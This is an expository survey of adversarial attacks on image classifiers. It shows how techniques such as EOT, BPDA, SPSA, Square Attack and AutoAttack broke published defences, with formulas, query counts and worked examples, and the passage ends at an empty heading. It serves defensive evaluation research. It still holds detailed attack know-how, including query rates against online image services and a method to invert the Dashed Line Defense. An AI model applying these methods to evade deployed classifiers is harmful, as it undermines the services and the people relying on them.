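The technique came from work on physical objects. A printed adversarial image often loses its effect when the camera moves or the light changes. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) treated viewpoint, lighting and camera noise as random transformations and optimised the colours of an object's surface across these transformations. For three-dimensional objects, they averaged over batches of 40 simulated views and reused up to 80% of the views from one step to the next because rendering was slow.

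They had a toy turtle 3D-printed with the pattern and photographed it 100 times from many angles. The classifier labelled it a rifle, the chosen target, in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in 2. It labelled a baseball an espresso, again the target, in 59 photographs and gave another wrong label in 31. Wider ranges of viewpoint and lighting generally required larger changes to the surface. A random defence with a wider range of choices should likewise be able to force the attacker to use more of the allowed perturbation, even if it does not stop the attack.

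### Random resizing and padding

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged each ImageNet photograph from 299 × 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then placed it at a random position in a black frame of 331 × 331. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The defence needs no training and lowered the Inception v3 network's accuracy on unaltered images by only 2.7 points.

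The strongest attack they tried used 21 fixed combinations and looked for a perturbation that fooled the network on all of them. They then tested the altered images on fresh random combinations. For Inception v3, the results were:

| Attack | Accuracy on the 21 combinations | Accuracy on random combinations |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 10/255 | 30.4% | 32.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.6% | 62.9% |
| DeepFool | 0.6% | 81.3% |

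The iterative attacks nearly always succeeded on the combinations they had optimised for and usually failed on others, which Athalye and colleagues describe as overfitting. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool also stop just past the decision boundary, so a slight shift can move their images back across it. In one of Xie's tests, enlarging images by a single pixel restored accuracy against Carlini-Wagner to 97.8%.

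Athalye and colleagues report 32.8% accuracy for Inception v3 under the strongest attack in Xie's paper, the single-step FGSM. Iterative attacks were less effective, which is the first warning sign. The defence also contributed little to this figure, since accuracy on the same FGSM images was 30.4% with the combinations the attacker knew.

Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all the combinations at once but called it "computationally impossible" and said it "may not even converge". EOT makes the attack practical by using fresh draws at each step instead of processing all 12,528 combinations together. With a budget of 0.031, smaller than FGSM's, Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy to 0.0% and always made the network predict the label they had chosen. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. An image that fools the network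 on 90% of draws would pass that test only 35% of the time, so the perturbations must have worked for nearly every combination.

They also objected to the argument that a classifier is more robust if attacking it takes more computation. A classifier that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. The computation required is a reason for confidence only if it makes the attack permanently infeasible.

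Xie's team also tested their method in the 2017 NIPS competition, where it came second of 107 entries when combined with Tramèr's ensemble-trained network. The competition's attackers could not optimise against a particular entry, so the result is not evidence of robustness to white-box attacks.

### Input transformations

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, argued that a strong transformation should be both random and non-differentiable. They tested three familiar ones on ImageNet: random cropping and rescaling, reducing pixel values to 3 bits, and JPEG compression. They also proposed two of their own:

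- Total variance minimisation keeps a random half of the pixel values and builds the smoothest image that roughly agrees with them.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5 × 5 patches of ordinary photographs. For each patch of the input, it finds the ten most similar patches in a database of a million and picks one of them at random.

A quilted image contains no pixels from the attacker at all. The attacker can still influence which patches the defence picks.

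In Guo's tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not the transformation. When the Carlini-Wagner attack made changes measuring 6% of the image's L2 norm, networks trained on transformed images kept 41% accuracy with cropping, 48% with total variance minimisation and 31% with quilting. Guo and colleagues criticised other defences for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows how it works. They expected their own defences to satisfy the principle but did not test them against an attacker who knew the transformation.

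Athalye and colleagues did. They used EOT alone against random cropping, and BPDA with the identity function against bit reduction and JPEG compression. Total variance minimisation and quilting required both techniques. At each step they drew several random versions g₁(x) to gₖ(x) of the transformed image and averaged the classifier's gradients at those versions:

(1/k) Σⱼ ∇ᵥL(v, y), evaluated at v = gⱼ(x)

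The strongest transformations had kept accuracy above 60% against changes of 1% of the image's norm, the smallest size in Guo's paper. The new attack reduced accuracy to 0% and made the classifier output the attacker's chosen label every time.

Guo's team had called randomness "particularly crucial", but an attacker using EOT only needs to know how the defence makes its random draw, not the result. After the attack, Guo's team told Athalye's group that quilting might do better if the attacker lacked full information about the process. That may be true, since the database of patches could be kept secret like a password, but nobody in the exchange tested it, and it is a weaker claim than white-box robustness. Carlini and Wagner had already got past MagNet's secret autoencoders by training substitutes for them, and an attacker could build a similar patch database from public photographs.

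### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, put the randomness inside the network. In each layer, their defence sets some of the units' outputs to zero, favouring the small ones, and scales up the rest. It makes r random draws with replacement, in which a unit's chance pⱼ is proportional to the size of its output. A unit survives if at least one draw picks it, which has probability

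qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ

The defence divides each surviving output by qⱼ, its probability of survival, which keeps the average output unchanged. For a layer with outputs of 6, 3 and 1 and three draws, the outputs survive with probabilities of 94%, 66% and 27%. If the smallest unit survives, its output rises from 1 to 3.7.

Dhillon's team tested the defence mainly with FGSM, averaging the gradient over random draws. Athalye and colleagues state that Dhillon's team used only single-step attacks, but the team also ran one iterative attack and noted that it was expensive and noisy.

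Athalye's group attacked with EOT, using ten draws per step, and reported 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. The derivation of EOT does not strictly apply here, because the probabilities depend on the units' outputs, which depend on the image. Averaging the gradients ignores how the probabilities change with the image.

*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) reported a more serious fault in the attack, which had been tested on a faulty copy of the defence. The original defence classifies an image by averaging the network's output over many random runs. Carlini, who took sole responsibility for the error, had left this step out. To restore normal accuracy on unaltered images, he had then doubled the number of draws per layer, which leaves more units in place, making the network less random.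 In the three-unit example, doubling the draws from three to six raises the smallest unit's chance of survival from 27% to 47%.

The 2018 attack failed against a correct implementation of the defence from Dhillon's team, with outputs averaged over 100 runs. Even after more than 10,000 steps, it reached the chosen label less than half the time, and accuracy stayed at the level the team had originally claimed.

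Dhillon and Carlini then looked for the warning signs and found that a transfer attack was beating a white-box one. Adversarial examples made for the same network without pruning reached the chosen label on the defended network 70% of the time. This suggested that the unpruned network had the more useful gradient, so they used BPDA with pruning in the forward pass and the unpruned network in the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 0.1%.

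The defence was therefore as weak as the 2018 paper had concluded, but for more than two years the published evidence did not show this, because the paper had attacked a faulty reimplementation. Dhillon and Carlini say that nobody would have found the error unless both teams had released their code, and that the need for a different number of draws should have been a clue at the time.

### Defences that run an inner loop

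Two of the ICLR defences tried to purify images with a generative model, a network that has learned what natural images look like. Both were based on the assumption that adversarial examples lie outside the range of natural images, and that moving an image back into that range would remove the perturbation.

In *PixelDefend* (2017), Song and colleagues used a PixelCNN, which estimates the probability of each pixel value from the values before it. Their defence goes through the image in order and replaces each value with the most probable one within a set distance of the original. They dismissed a white-box attack through the whole procedure because the gradients vanish over so many steps and the attack would take a lot of computation.

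BPDA avoids both problems in the backward pass. The purified image is close to the input by design, so the attacker can replace purification with the identity function there and never has to differentiate through the loop. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the 46% that Song's team had reported to 9%, at a budget of 0.031. They used a newer version of the generative model because a trained one was available, so this too was not an exact copy of the defence. SPSA, which does not use the model's gradients, later provided a separate test of PixelDefend.

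Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa proposed *Defense-GAN* (2018), which uses a generator G that turns a vector z of random numbers into an image. To classify x, the defence searches for the z whose image is closest to x, and gives the classifier that image:

label(x) = label(G(z*)), where z* minimises ‖G(z) − x‖

The search uses many steps of gradient descent from several random starting points. When the inventors ran the Carlini-Wagner attack through all these steps, it succeeded 30% of the time on their most vulnerable network and less than 5% on the strongest. These low rates are the third warning sign, because the attack had no limit on the perturbation.

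For this kind of defence, Athalye and colleagues proposed reparameterisation. If g is the purifying loop, the attacker looks for a function h that produces only images the loop leaves alone, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then optimises z instead of the pixels, and the loop drops out of the problem. For Defense-GAN, h is the generator itself:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is the misclassification term. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. The attack ran 50,000 steps in under a minute per image and always succeeded on MNIST. The average L2 norm of the change was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for a network with no defence.

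This refutes the idea behind the defence, since the generator can produce digits that the classifier gets wrong. It does not break Defense-GAN as built, because the real search is imperfect. Even when the generator can produce x, the search often ends at a slightly different image, which the classifier then labels correctly. The attackers then switched to BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time and left accuracy at 55%.

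Even that partial success required large changes. Converted to the ordinary L2 norm, the successful perturbations measured up to about 4.0, and Carlini and Wagner had found that people begin to notice a change to a digit at 3.7 or 3.8. Defense-GAN therefore did best of the seven, but partly because its search is inaccurate. This is a poor basis for security, since a better search would bring the defence closer to the version that failed every time. Samangouei's team had reported good results on two simple datasets, and warned that the method depends on a well-trained generator and on settings that are hard to choose without knowing the attack. Later groups returned to purification with diffusion models, which generate far better images.

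### The local intrinsic dimensionality detector

The last of the seven was a detector. Ma and colleagues measured local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how an image's nearest neighbours are spaced. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances to the k nearest images in a batch of ordinary ones, measured in one of the network's layers, then

LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ/rₖ) ]

If an image's four nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, its estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is 1.7. If the distances are 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the estimate is 8.5, because the image is about equally far from all its neighbours. Ma and colleagues found higher values for adversarial examples than for ordinary images, and trained a simple classifier on the values from all the network's layers to tell the two apart.

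Ma and colleagues tried to evade their own detector, which is based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), by adding a penalty for high LID to the Carlini-Wagner attack. The modified attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues explain that the LID formula has a gradient, but it is misleading because it gives the best direction relative to the image's current neighbours, which change as the image moves.

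They made high-confidence adversarial examples for the classifier and ignored the detector, rather than trying to repair this gradient. With a budget of 0.015, these examples reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of them, compared with 98% of unaltered images. If an attack must both fool the classifier (98% do) and pass the detector (97% do), about 95% succeed and 5% fail. This matches the 5% accuracy given in the summary of their results, although the summary lists the budget as 0.031.

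Ma's team replied that they had proposed LID as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. Athalye's group recorded this reply, which fairly describes the paper's main purpose. But Ma's team had also presented their own failed attack as evidence that the detector was hard to evade, and the new result disproved this. The result also weakens the scientific claim, because a high LID may be a by-product of certain attacks rather than a property of adversarial examples in general. Bo Li, one of the detector's inventors, told WIRED that the attack revealed "some problems we need to take into account".

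### All nine defences

The table gives the accuracy the defenders reported and the accuracy under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues. Budgets are in the L-infinity norm unless noted.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Technique | Reported | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | BPDA | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, 1% of L2 norm | BPDA and EOT | over 60% | 0% |
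| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | EOT, later BPDA | — | 0%, later 0.1% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | BPDA | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, L2 norm of about 4.0 | BPDA | over 95% | 55% |
| LID detector | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | High-confidence examples | attack never succeeded | 5% |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | PGD | 46% | 47% |
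| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | PGD | 16% | 15% |

The two defences that kept their claimed accuracy both use adversarial training and leave the gradient intact. In cascade adversarial training, Na and colleagues made iterative adversarial examples for one network and added them to the training data of a second, which otherwise trained on single-step examples. The second network's accuracy of 16% is low, given that PGD training keeps over 70% at the same perturbation budget, but Na's team had tested it with the Carlini-Wagner attack and reported the result.

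Adding one of the broken defences to PGD training did not help. Thermometer encoding lowered its accuracy, and PixelDefend left it about the same.

Zachary Lipton, who helped develop stochastic activation pruning, told WIRED that he had not studied the analysis closely but found it plausible that attackers could evade every existing defence. Google declined to comment on the attack on its thermometer encoding defence.

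BPDA and EOT require the attacker to understand the defence well enough to choose a stand-in, and a bad choice can make a weak defence look strong. Dhillon and Carlini warn that BPDA gives the wrong gradient by design, and that attacks often do worse with it than without it unless the attacker applies it very carefully.

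## Attacks that estimate the gradient from outputs alone

An attack that uses only the classifier's outputs treats the defence and the network as one function and measures how the output changes when the input does. It therefore needs no substitute for the steps that block the gradient. The attack requires many queries, which are runs of the classifier on an altered image.

### Two queries per pixel value

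The simplest estimate of a gradient changes one pixel value at a time. If f is the attacker's loss, h a small number and eᵢ a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, then

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)) / 2h

A finite difference estimates the slope for one pixel value from two queries, one with the value raised by a small amount h and one with it lowered by h. If h = 0.0001 and the outputs are 1.0003 and 0.9997, the estimated slope is 0.0006 / 0.0002 = 3. Inception v3 takes images with 268,203 values, so estimating a single gradient takes 536,406 queries. At ten milliseconds per query, that is about an hour and a half, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

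Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, made the method practical for large images. They started from the Carlini-Wagner attack and replaced its logits with the logarithms of the probabilities. This leaves the margin unchanged, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. They then cut the number of queries in three ways:

- The attack estimates the slope for 128 randomly chosen values, updates those values at once, and moves on to another 128.
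- It searches for a perturbation of only 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges it to the size of the image. For difficult images it raises the resolution to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128 as it runs.
- At the higher resolutions, it samples more often from regions where the perturbation is already large.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are small enough not to need the last two measures, ZOO reached the chosen label 98.9% and 96.8% of the time. Its average L2 distances were within about 5% of the white-box attack's. On Inception v3, an untargeted version succeeded on 88.9% of images within 1,500 iterations, with an average L2 norm of 1.20 compared with 0.37 for the white-box attack. That many iterations take 384,000 queries, fewer than estimating one full gradient would require. Targeted attacks on ImageNet need far more queries. ZOO took 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries, to get an image of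 a bagel classified as a grand piano.

### SPSA: changing every pixel at once

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a general optimisation method from 1992, changes all the pixel values together. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned it into an attack on image classifiers. Each step works as follows:

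1. Draw n random directions v, in which every entry is +1 or −1.
2. For each direction, query the classifier at x + δv and x − δv, and compute g = v × (f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)) / 2δ.
3. Average the n estimates and move the image in the direction that lowers f, the logit margin of the true class.
4. Project the image back into the budget.

Suppose an image has three pixel values, all 0.5, and f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃, so the true gradient is (3, −2, 1). With δ = 0.01 and v = (1, −1, 1), the queries at x + δv and x − δv return 1.06 and 0.94. The slope along v is 0.12 / 0.02 = 6, and multiplying it by v gives the estimate (6, −6, 6). All three signs are right, but the sizes are wrong. The direction (1, 1, 1) gives (2, 2, 2), which has the wrong sign for the second value. The directions (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1) give (0, 0, 0) and (4, −4, −4). The average of the four estimates is the true gradient,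 (3, −2, 1), because each pixel's contributions to the estimates for the other pixels cancel out.

Those four directions took eight queries, and finite differences would have needed six. But on a large image, SPSA can stop early and still have a usable direction for every pixel. For a linear function of D values, the average of n estimates has a cosine similarity of roughly √(n/(n + D)) with the true gradient. With 8,192 directions, the number Uesato's team used, this is about 0.85 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.17 for an Inception v3 image, and even 0.17 is enough to make progress over many steps.

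The attack ran for at most 100 steps, so it could use up to 1.6 million queries per image, although it often finished in fewer than ten steps. Uesato and colleagues also compared SPSA with ZOO and with natural evolution strategies (NES), which draws its directions from a Gaussian distribution. With 2,048 estimates per step, SPSA and NES both reduced an undefended ImageNet network to 2% accuracy, and ZOO reduced it to 43%. The comparison put ZOO at a disadvantage because it left out ZOO's low-resolution search and its sampling of important regions.

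### Four defences under stronger attacks

Uesato and colleagues repeated each defence's original evaluation under standard conditions, then attacked the complete system. They needed SPSA for only two of the four defences.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Original type of attack | Stronger attack | Accuracy under stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
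| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | PGD through the whole system | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | Gradient averaged over random draws | 1% |

The PixelDefend result is close to the 9% accuracy that Athalye's group measured with BPDA in the same month. The two groups used different attacks and different versions of the defence, so an error in either test is a less likely explanation for the low accuracy. Every SPSA query had to run the purification loop, which took so much computation that Uesato's team could test only 100 images.

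The high-level guided denoiser, by Liao and colleagues, won the 2017 NIPS competition against more than 100 attacks. The network cleans an image before classification and is trained to minimise the difference between the classifier's logits for the cleaned image and for the unaltered original. Liao's team described one of their tests as white-box, but the attack used the gradient of the classifier without the denoiser. Gradients can pass through the denoiser, so Uesato and colleagues treated the two networks as one and ran PGD.

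Uesato and colleagues used these results to make a general argument about evaluation. A defender wants to know the average worst-case loss within the budget, but a test measures the average loss on the images that one attack finds, which cannot be higher. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack. The guided denoiser had 75% accuracy under one attack and 0% under another, so its obscurity to the first was at least 75 percentage points.

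A weak attack therefore measures an easier problem than the one the defender claims to have solved. Ordinary test error avoids this fault because a random sample of test images gives an unbiased estimate. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking in advance whether the evaluation would find adversarial examples if they existed. An attack transferred from the undefended classifier usually would not find them, because it was not designed to target the defended system.

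### Why a gradient-free success points to masking

If SPSA finds adversarial examples where PGD found none, the network was masking its gradient. Athalye's group had listed this pattern, in which a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, among their warning signs.

SPSA can succeed in such cases because it compares two points a finite distance apart. The gradient gives only the slope at a single point, which rounding can make zero and small bumps can make misleading. With δ = 0.01, SPSA compares images whose pixels differ by about five steps on the 0–255 scale, which is often enough to cross a rounding threshold. ZOO's h of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one step, so against a defence that rounds pixel values, both of its queries would usually return the same output.

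Uesato and colleagues also used SPSA to check a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network for gradient masking. The network's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and PGD failed but SPSA succeeded on only 0.2% of images. They called this evidence far from conclusive. A gradient-free attack can fail for other reasons, such as too few queries, so its failure is much weaker evidence against masking than its success is for it.

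### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating gradients, with one query per attempt. Under an L-infinity budget, it first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide and moves each stripe's colour values up or down by the full ε. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, sets the change in each colour channel to +ε or −ε throughout the square, and keeps the result if the margin of the true class falls. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, from 50 × 50 pixels to 3 × 3 on a 224 × 224 image.

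Square patches suit convolutional networks because each filter processes a small square of pixels. A square patch completely covers more filter positions than any other shape of the same area. Measurements on ResNet-50 support this explanation. When the attack altered randomly scattered pixels, with a random sign for each value, it needed 401 queries on average. Altering the same number of pixels in squares reduced this to 153, and giving each colour channel one sign per square reduced it to 73.

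With a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images for Inception v3 and on none for ResNet-50. Successful attacks took an average of 197 queries on Inception v3 (median 24) and 73 on ResNet-50 (median 11). These attacks were untargeted and had a fairly large budget, so the results are not directly comparable with those of ZOO, which searches for the smallest change.

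Square Attack also revealed gradient masking that PGD had not. Mądry's MNIST network had seemed fairly robust to L2 perturbations because PGD did badly on it. At an L2 norm of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts left 36.0% accuracy, while a single run of Square Attack left 2.4%. On an MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, one run of Square Attack left 2.6% accuracy, compared with 5.0% for PGD with 10,000 restarts. On the CIFAR-10 version, PGD with 100 restarts was still stronger, leaving 1.7% accuracy compared with 7.2% for Square Attack.

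Attacks that don't use gradients can still be weak. SignHunter, another score-based attack, left Mądry's network with 94.9% accuracy in the same L2 test, because it tries only perturbations that change every pixel value by the same amount.

### Attacks that see only the label

ZOO, SPSA and Square Attack all need the classifier's scores. A decision-based attack uses only the final label, which stays the same until the image crosses a decision boundary. The Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, therefore starts from an image that already has a wrong label. It proposes random moves that bring this image closer to the original and keeps those that preserve the wrong label. It discards the information from every rejected move and needs a very large number of queries.

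Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the rejected moves as well. Each round has three parts:

1. From a point on the boundary, try B small random moves u. Count a move as +1 if it leads to a wrong label and −1 if it leads back to the correct one. The average of these signs times the moves, (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu) u, estimates the direction that leads most directly into the wrong class.
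2. Take a step in that direction, halving its length until the label is wrong.
3. Use binary search between the new image and the original to return to the boundary, now closer to the original.

If B is 100 and the binary search takes ten queries, a round uses a little over 110 queries. The estimate works only near the boundary, because far from it every move would give the same label. *Back in Black* (2021) reports that the method succeeded more often than the Boundary Attack, with smaller perturbations.

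Query counts matter to attackers because online services limit how quickly users can send queries. Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen, Jordan and Wainwright wrote their paper. At that rate, 384,000 queries would take over three and a half hours, and 197 would take about seven seconds. A service can also block customers who send many nearly identical images.

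### Smoothing the loss by random sampling

An attacker with full access can combine exact gradients with the random sampling that makes SPSA robust to bumps. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, added Gaussian noise to the current image m times, computed the gradient at each noisy copy, and used the average in PGD:

(1/m) Σᵢ ∇L(x + ηᵢ, y)

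Averaging gradients over many nearby points estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss. Suppose the loss rises with an overall slope of 1, but small bumps add 5 to the slope or subtract 5 from it. The gradient at any single point is then 6 or −4, and it has the wrong sign at nearly half of the points. The average over many points is close to 1.

EOT also averages gradients, but only over a defence's random choices at one image, so it doesn't help against a bumpy loss in a deterministic defence. For random defences, Eustratiadis and colleagues averaged over both the random choices and nearby images. They tested six defences on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Against k-WTA, a deterministic defence that replaces the network's ReLU units with a discontinuous function, 100 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 48.2%, and 100 smoothed steps reduced it to 30.7%. Against weight-covariance alignment, a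 random defence, smoothing lowered accuracy under attack from 58.6% to 37.6%.

Part of the gain could come from extra computation, since each smoothed step needs m gradients. But adding steps to plain PGD was less effective, as ten smoothed steps cut k-WTA's accuracy to 33.1%, well below its accuracy after 100 ordinary steps.

Smoothing also strengthened ZOO on k-WTA, cutting accuracy under attack from 70.2% to 64.5%. Without smoothing, ZOO was much weaker than PGD, so an evaluator who compared the two to check k-WTA for gradient masking would have found nothing suspicious, even though the loss was bumpy enough to hide many adversarial examples.

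### Defences that alter the scores

A company that offers a classifier online can keep the classifier's weights private but usually returns scores. Several defences try to make those scores useless to an attacker, some by adding randomness. Random noise defence (RND) adds Gaussian noise to each input, so a small change in the score may come from the noise rather than the attacker's change to the image. The noise also causes some errors on ordinary images.

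Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, leaves the label alone and changes the margin between the top two scores. Its linear version divides the range of margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the slope within each one:

D(L) = 2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L

With τ = 6, the defence reports a true margin of 5 as 1 and a true margin of 4 as 2. When a change to the image lowers the true margin, the reported margin rises, so the attack rejects the change. An attacker who knows this can look for a higher reported margin instead, so the designers also proposed a version based on a sine curve, which has both rising and falling stretches.

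In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) evaded the sine version with a small change to Square Attack. The modified attack starts by minimising the margin, then alternates between maximising and minimising it, switching whenever progress stalls. On one ImageNet network, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

Their own proposal, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), splits each interval into narrow bands that alternate between two branches. If b is the start of the interval and h a constant, the returned margin is

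upper branch: b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)

lower branch: b + hτ − h(L − b)

As the true margin falls, the returned margin falls on the upper branch and rises on the lower branch. With the paper's settings of τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a true margin of 3.0 is on the upper branch and becomes 3.9. If the attack finds an image with a true margin of 2.8, on the lower branch, the returned margin is 0.96 and the attack accepts the image. It then rejects better images with true margins of 2.6, which becomes 1.02 on the lower branch, and 2.5, which becomes 3.55 on the upper branch. The attack can make no further progress unless it finds an image that is already misclassified.

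Fu and colleagues tested the defence with four versions of Square Attack, each limited to 2,500 queries and a budget of 0.05. One of them, simulated annealing, sometimes accepts a worse image, but less often as it runs. These are the accuracies for a WideResNet-50 on images it had originally labelled correctly.

| Version of Square Attack | No defence | AAA, sine | AAA, linear | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
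| Standard | 1.6% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Alternating direction | 5.9% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Fixed chance of accepting a worse image | 36.4% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

Fu and colleagues take 60.9% accuracy, measured under simulated annealing, as DLD's worst case and compare it with 36.8% and 22.2% for the two versions of AAA. But simulated annealing is too weak an attack to show much about any defence, because it left 58.1% accuracy on the undefended network, where the standard attack left 1.6%.

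The formulas also allow a much simpler attack that none of the four versions uses. Within an interval, the upper branch returns only values above b + hτ and the lower branch only values below it. Anyone who knows τ and h can therefore tell which branch a value came from and solve for the true margin. For example, a returned value of 0.96 is below 1.8, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.96) / 0.3 = 2.8. Standard Square Attack could then run on the recovered margins as if the defence were absent, so DLD depends on keeping τ and h secret.

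Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, proposed a different defence, Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), which uses the network's derivatives to slightly change the probabilities returned for each query. It aims to turn the gradient of the returned margin as far as possible from that of the true margin, while keeping the label and limiting the total change in the probabilities to 0.5. The average change on ImageNet was 0.58, exceeding the limit, perhaps because GCD rescales the probabilities after changing them. GCD adds about 15% to the time per query.

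On ten ImageNet images, the average angle between the gradients of the returned and true margins ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, often near 50°. When the angle is below 90°, a small step down the returned margin still lowers the true one, but more slowly. At 50°, a random search with very small steps would make the wrong decision about 28% of the time. GCD therefore slows an attack more than it misdirects it. With a limit of 1,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 network, GCD cut the success rate of Square Attack from 99.4% to 30.7%, while the sine version of AAA cut it to 43.4%.

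Javeri and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks on an ImageNet vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. One averaged ten responses to each query and succeeded 24.0% of the time. The other, Pendulum, reversed direction when it stalled, much like Fu's attack on AAA, and succeeded 30.1% of the time. The paper gives 30.1% as GCD's worst case, although ordinary Square Attack had already reached 33.8% on the same network. Averaging could hardly have helped, because GCD is deterministic and gives the same response each time. Pendulum suits defences that reverse the slope, which GCD mostly does not do. Neither attack was designed around GCD's method of choosing probabilities. The paper also leaves out DLD, so the two defences of 2026 have not been compared directly.

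Both defences preserve every label, so they don't move the decision boundary. HopSkipJump, which sees only labels, would receive the same answers with or without either defence. Fu and colleagues say this about DLD and place label-only attacks outside its scope.

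## Standard attack pipelines and attacks built for one defence

By 2020 an evaluator could choose from dozens of attacks, but most worked well only with a suitable loss, step size and number of steps. The inventors of a defence usually chose these themselves, often badly. In February 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues responded with *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, which broke thirteen published defences with attacks designed for each one. In March, Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks that needs no tuning.

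### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size. Large steps overshoot a maximum, and small ones take too long to reach it. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, regardless of how many remain. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size according to the attack's progress.

APGD starts with a step of twice the budget, which can carry a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. It then reviews the step size at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either condition holds:

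- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since.

With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, APGD starts with a step size of 16. If only 12 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, it cuts the step size to 8 and continues from the image with the highest loss so far. The evaluator only has to choose the number of steps, and the checkpoints scale with it, so a 1,000-step attack runs for 220 steps before its first checkpoint.

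APGD with the cross-entropy loss beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 defended networks. Average robust accuracy was 54.0% under APGD, only slightly below the 54.8% under the most successful PGD setting. Switching PGD's loss from cross-entropy to the logit margin of the Carlini-Wagner attack made a bigger difference, lowering the average to 50.4%.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

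Cross-entropy loses its gradient when the logits are very large, as it did with defensive distillation. The logit margin is much safer, but it still grows and shrinks with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle hide its gradient too. Croce and Hein therefore divided the margin by another difference between logits. They called the result the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = (z_other − z_y) / (z_first − z_third)

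Here z_y is the logit of the true class, z_other is the largest logit among the wrong classes, and z_first and z_third are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. The loss is positive only when the classifier mislabels the image.

Suppose the logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, and the first class is the true one. The loss is (1.0 − 2.0) / (2.0 − 0.1) = −0.53. If an attack changes the logits to 1.2, 1.5 and 0.1, the loss rises to 0.3 / 1.4 = 0.21. If a defence multiplies the original logits by 1,000, the numerator and denominator both grow 1,000-fold, so the loss and its gradient stay the same. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because the constant cancels in both differences.

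The choice of attack can greatly change a network's measured robustness. A 2019 network by Atzmon and colleagues correctly labelled 81.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. APGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, but APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss reduced it to 41.2%.

The targeted version replaces z_other with the target's logit and z_third with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. Without the second change, if the target ranked third, the numerator and denominator would be equal in size and the loss would stay at −1 however the image changed.

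### FAB

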